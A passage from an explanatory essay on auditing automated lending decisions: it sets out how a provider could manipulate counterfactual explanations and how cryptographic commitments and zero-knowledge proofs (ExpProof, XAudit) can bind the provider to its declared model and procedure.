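Similarly, in the law school experiment, restricting race to its two real values made the explanations sensible for students. But under L2 it also removed the changes of race from the white students' explanations, and an auditor could have used those changes as evidence.

*XAudit* also assumes that the provider tells the truth. An auditor can check with one query that a counterfactual is valid and can sample nearer cases to look for a closer one, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. If the provider answers every query from a model other than the one it deploys, the auditor can't detect it. The paper suggests having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

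A counterfactual can show an auditor where to test a model, so Bordt and colleagues go too far in calling explanations useless to an auditor who can query it. However, the explanation may save few queries. In the loan example, an auditor could find the €52,000 boundary without one by repeatedly halving the range between €40,000 and €100,000, and ten queries would locate it to within €60. Their argument is much stronger against relying on an explanation that the provider was free to choose, and the remedy is to remove that freedom before anyone applies.

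### What a provider has to fix in advance

A provider's prior commitment has to cover every choice that could change the explanation. For each choice, the table lists what the provider could do if the commitment left it open.

| Choice to fix | What the provider could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Model version | Make decisions with one model and explain another |
| Distance, including the charge for each category | Pick a distance that keeps sex out of the explanation |
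| Reference population | Turn "€12,000 more" into "three more years" by using public employees' incomes |
| Features the search may change | Freeze sex for some applicants only |
| Search method and stopping point | Stop at a convenient counterfactual |
| Random seeds | Rerun the search until it returns a convenient result |
| Tie-breaking rule | Choose freely among equally near counterfactuals |

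The lender can make this commitment without publishing its model. A cryptographic commitment is a short string computed from secret data, such as the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the data, and the lender can't later find different data that match it. If the lender publishes the string before the first application arrives, it can't replace the model unnoticed. The string has to be public. Otherwise, the lender could give different applicants different strings.

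Even if the provider must fix the seeds in advance, it can first try many and declare the most convenient one. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a solution in which the provider commits to a secret random number, the recipient then sends another, and their sum determines the random steps. Neither side can steer the result, because the provider has to choose first and the recipient doesn't know the provider's number.

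### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A commitment alone doesn't show that the lender used the committed model. *ExpProof* therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. For each applicant, the lender sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The applicant's computer can check the proof without seeing the model's weights, although the system makes the model's general structure public.

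*ExpProof* applies this to LIME, a method that explains a decision by fitting a simple linear model to cases around the applicant's file. One variant, closer to a counterfactual search, moves away from the file in several random directions until the decision changes, then applies LIME at the nearest point where it changed. The table gives the resources required for small neural networks with two layers of 16 units each.

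| | LIME | Variant that searches for the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The researchers used a server with 64 processors and did not explicitly run the work in parallel. At 4.85 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refused applicants would occupy such a server for about 34 days. That may be practical for a bank, but many models in use are far larger than these. Preparing the networks for the proof system also lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

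Proving that a counterfactual is valid should take relatively little computation, because it involves only two runs of the model, one on the applicant's file and one on the changed version. Proving that it is the nearest is much harder, because the proof has to cover every nearer case. The boundary search in *ExpProof* doesn't do this, since it tries only a few directions. The paper mentions earlier work that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a neural network's decision stays the same within a given distance of a file. If that distance reached to the counterfactual, such a proof would show that no nearer counterfactual exists.

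Even a perfect proof shows only that the lender followed its declared procedure, which it may have chosen because it gives the results the lender wants. The lender could also commit to a model trained to produce harmless explanations, like the networks Slack and colleagues built to mislead a search. *ExpProof* acknowledges this gap and points to separate research on proving how a model was trained. Such a proof would still not show that the distance reflects the effort anyone would need to make the changes, that the applicant's data are correct, or that the lender's staff followed the model's decision.

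Cryptographic proofs could be more useful for direct testing than for explanations. A lender would have to prove that each answer to the auditor came from the same committed model that decides real applications, which would close the loophole that *XAudit* could not. Checking 36 pairs takes 72 predictions, and each LIME proof in *ExpProof* already covers predictions for 300 cases, so proving the answers to a basic discrimination test should take minutes for models this small.
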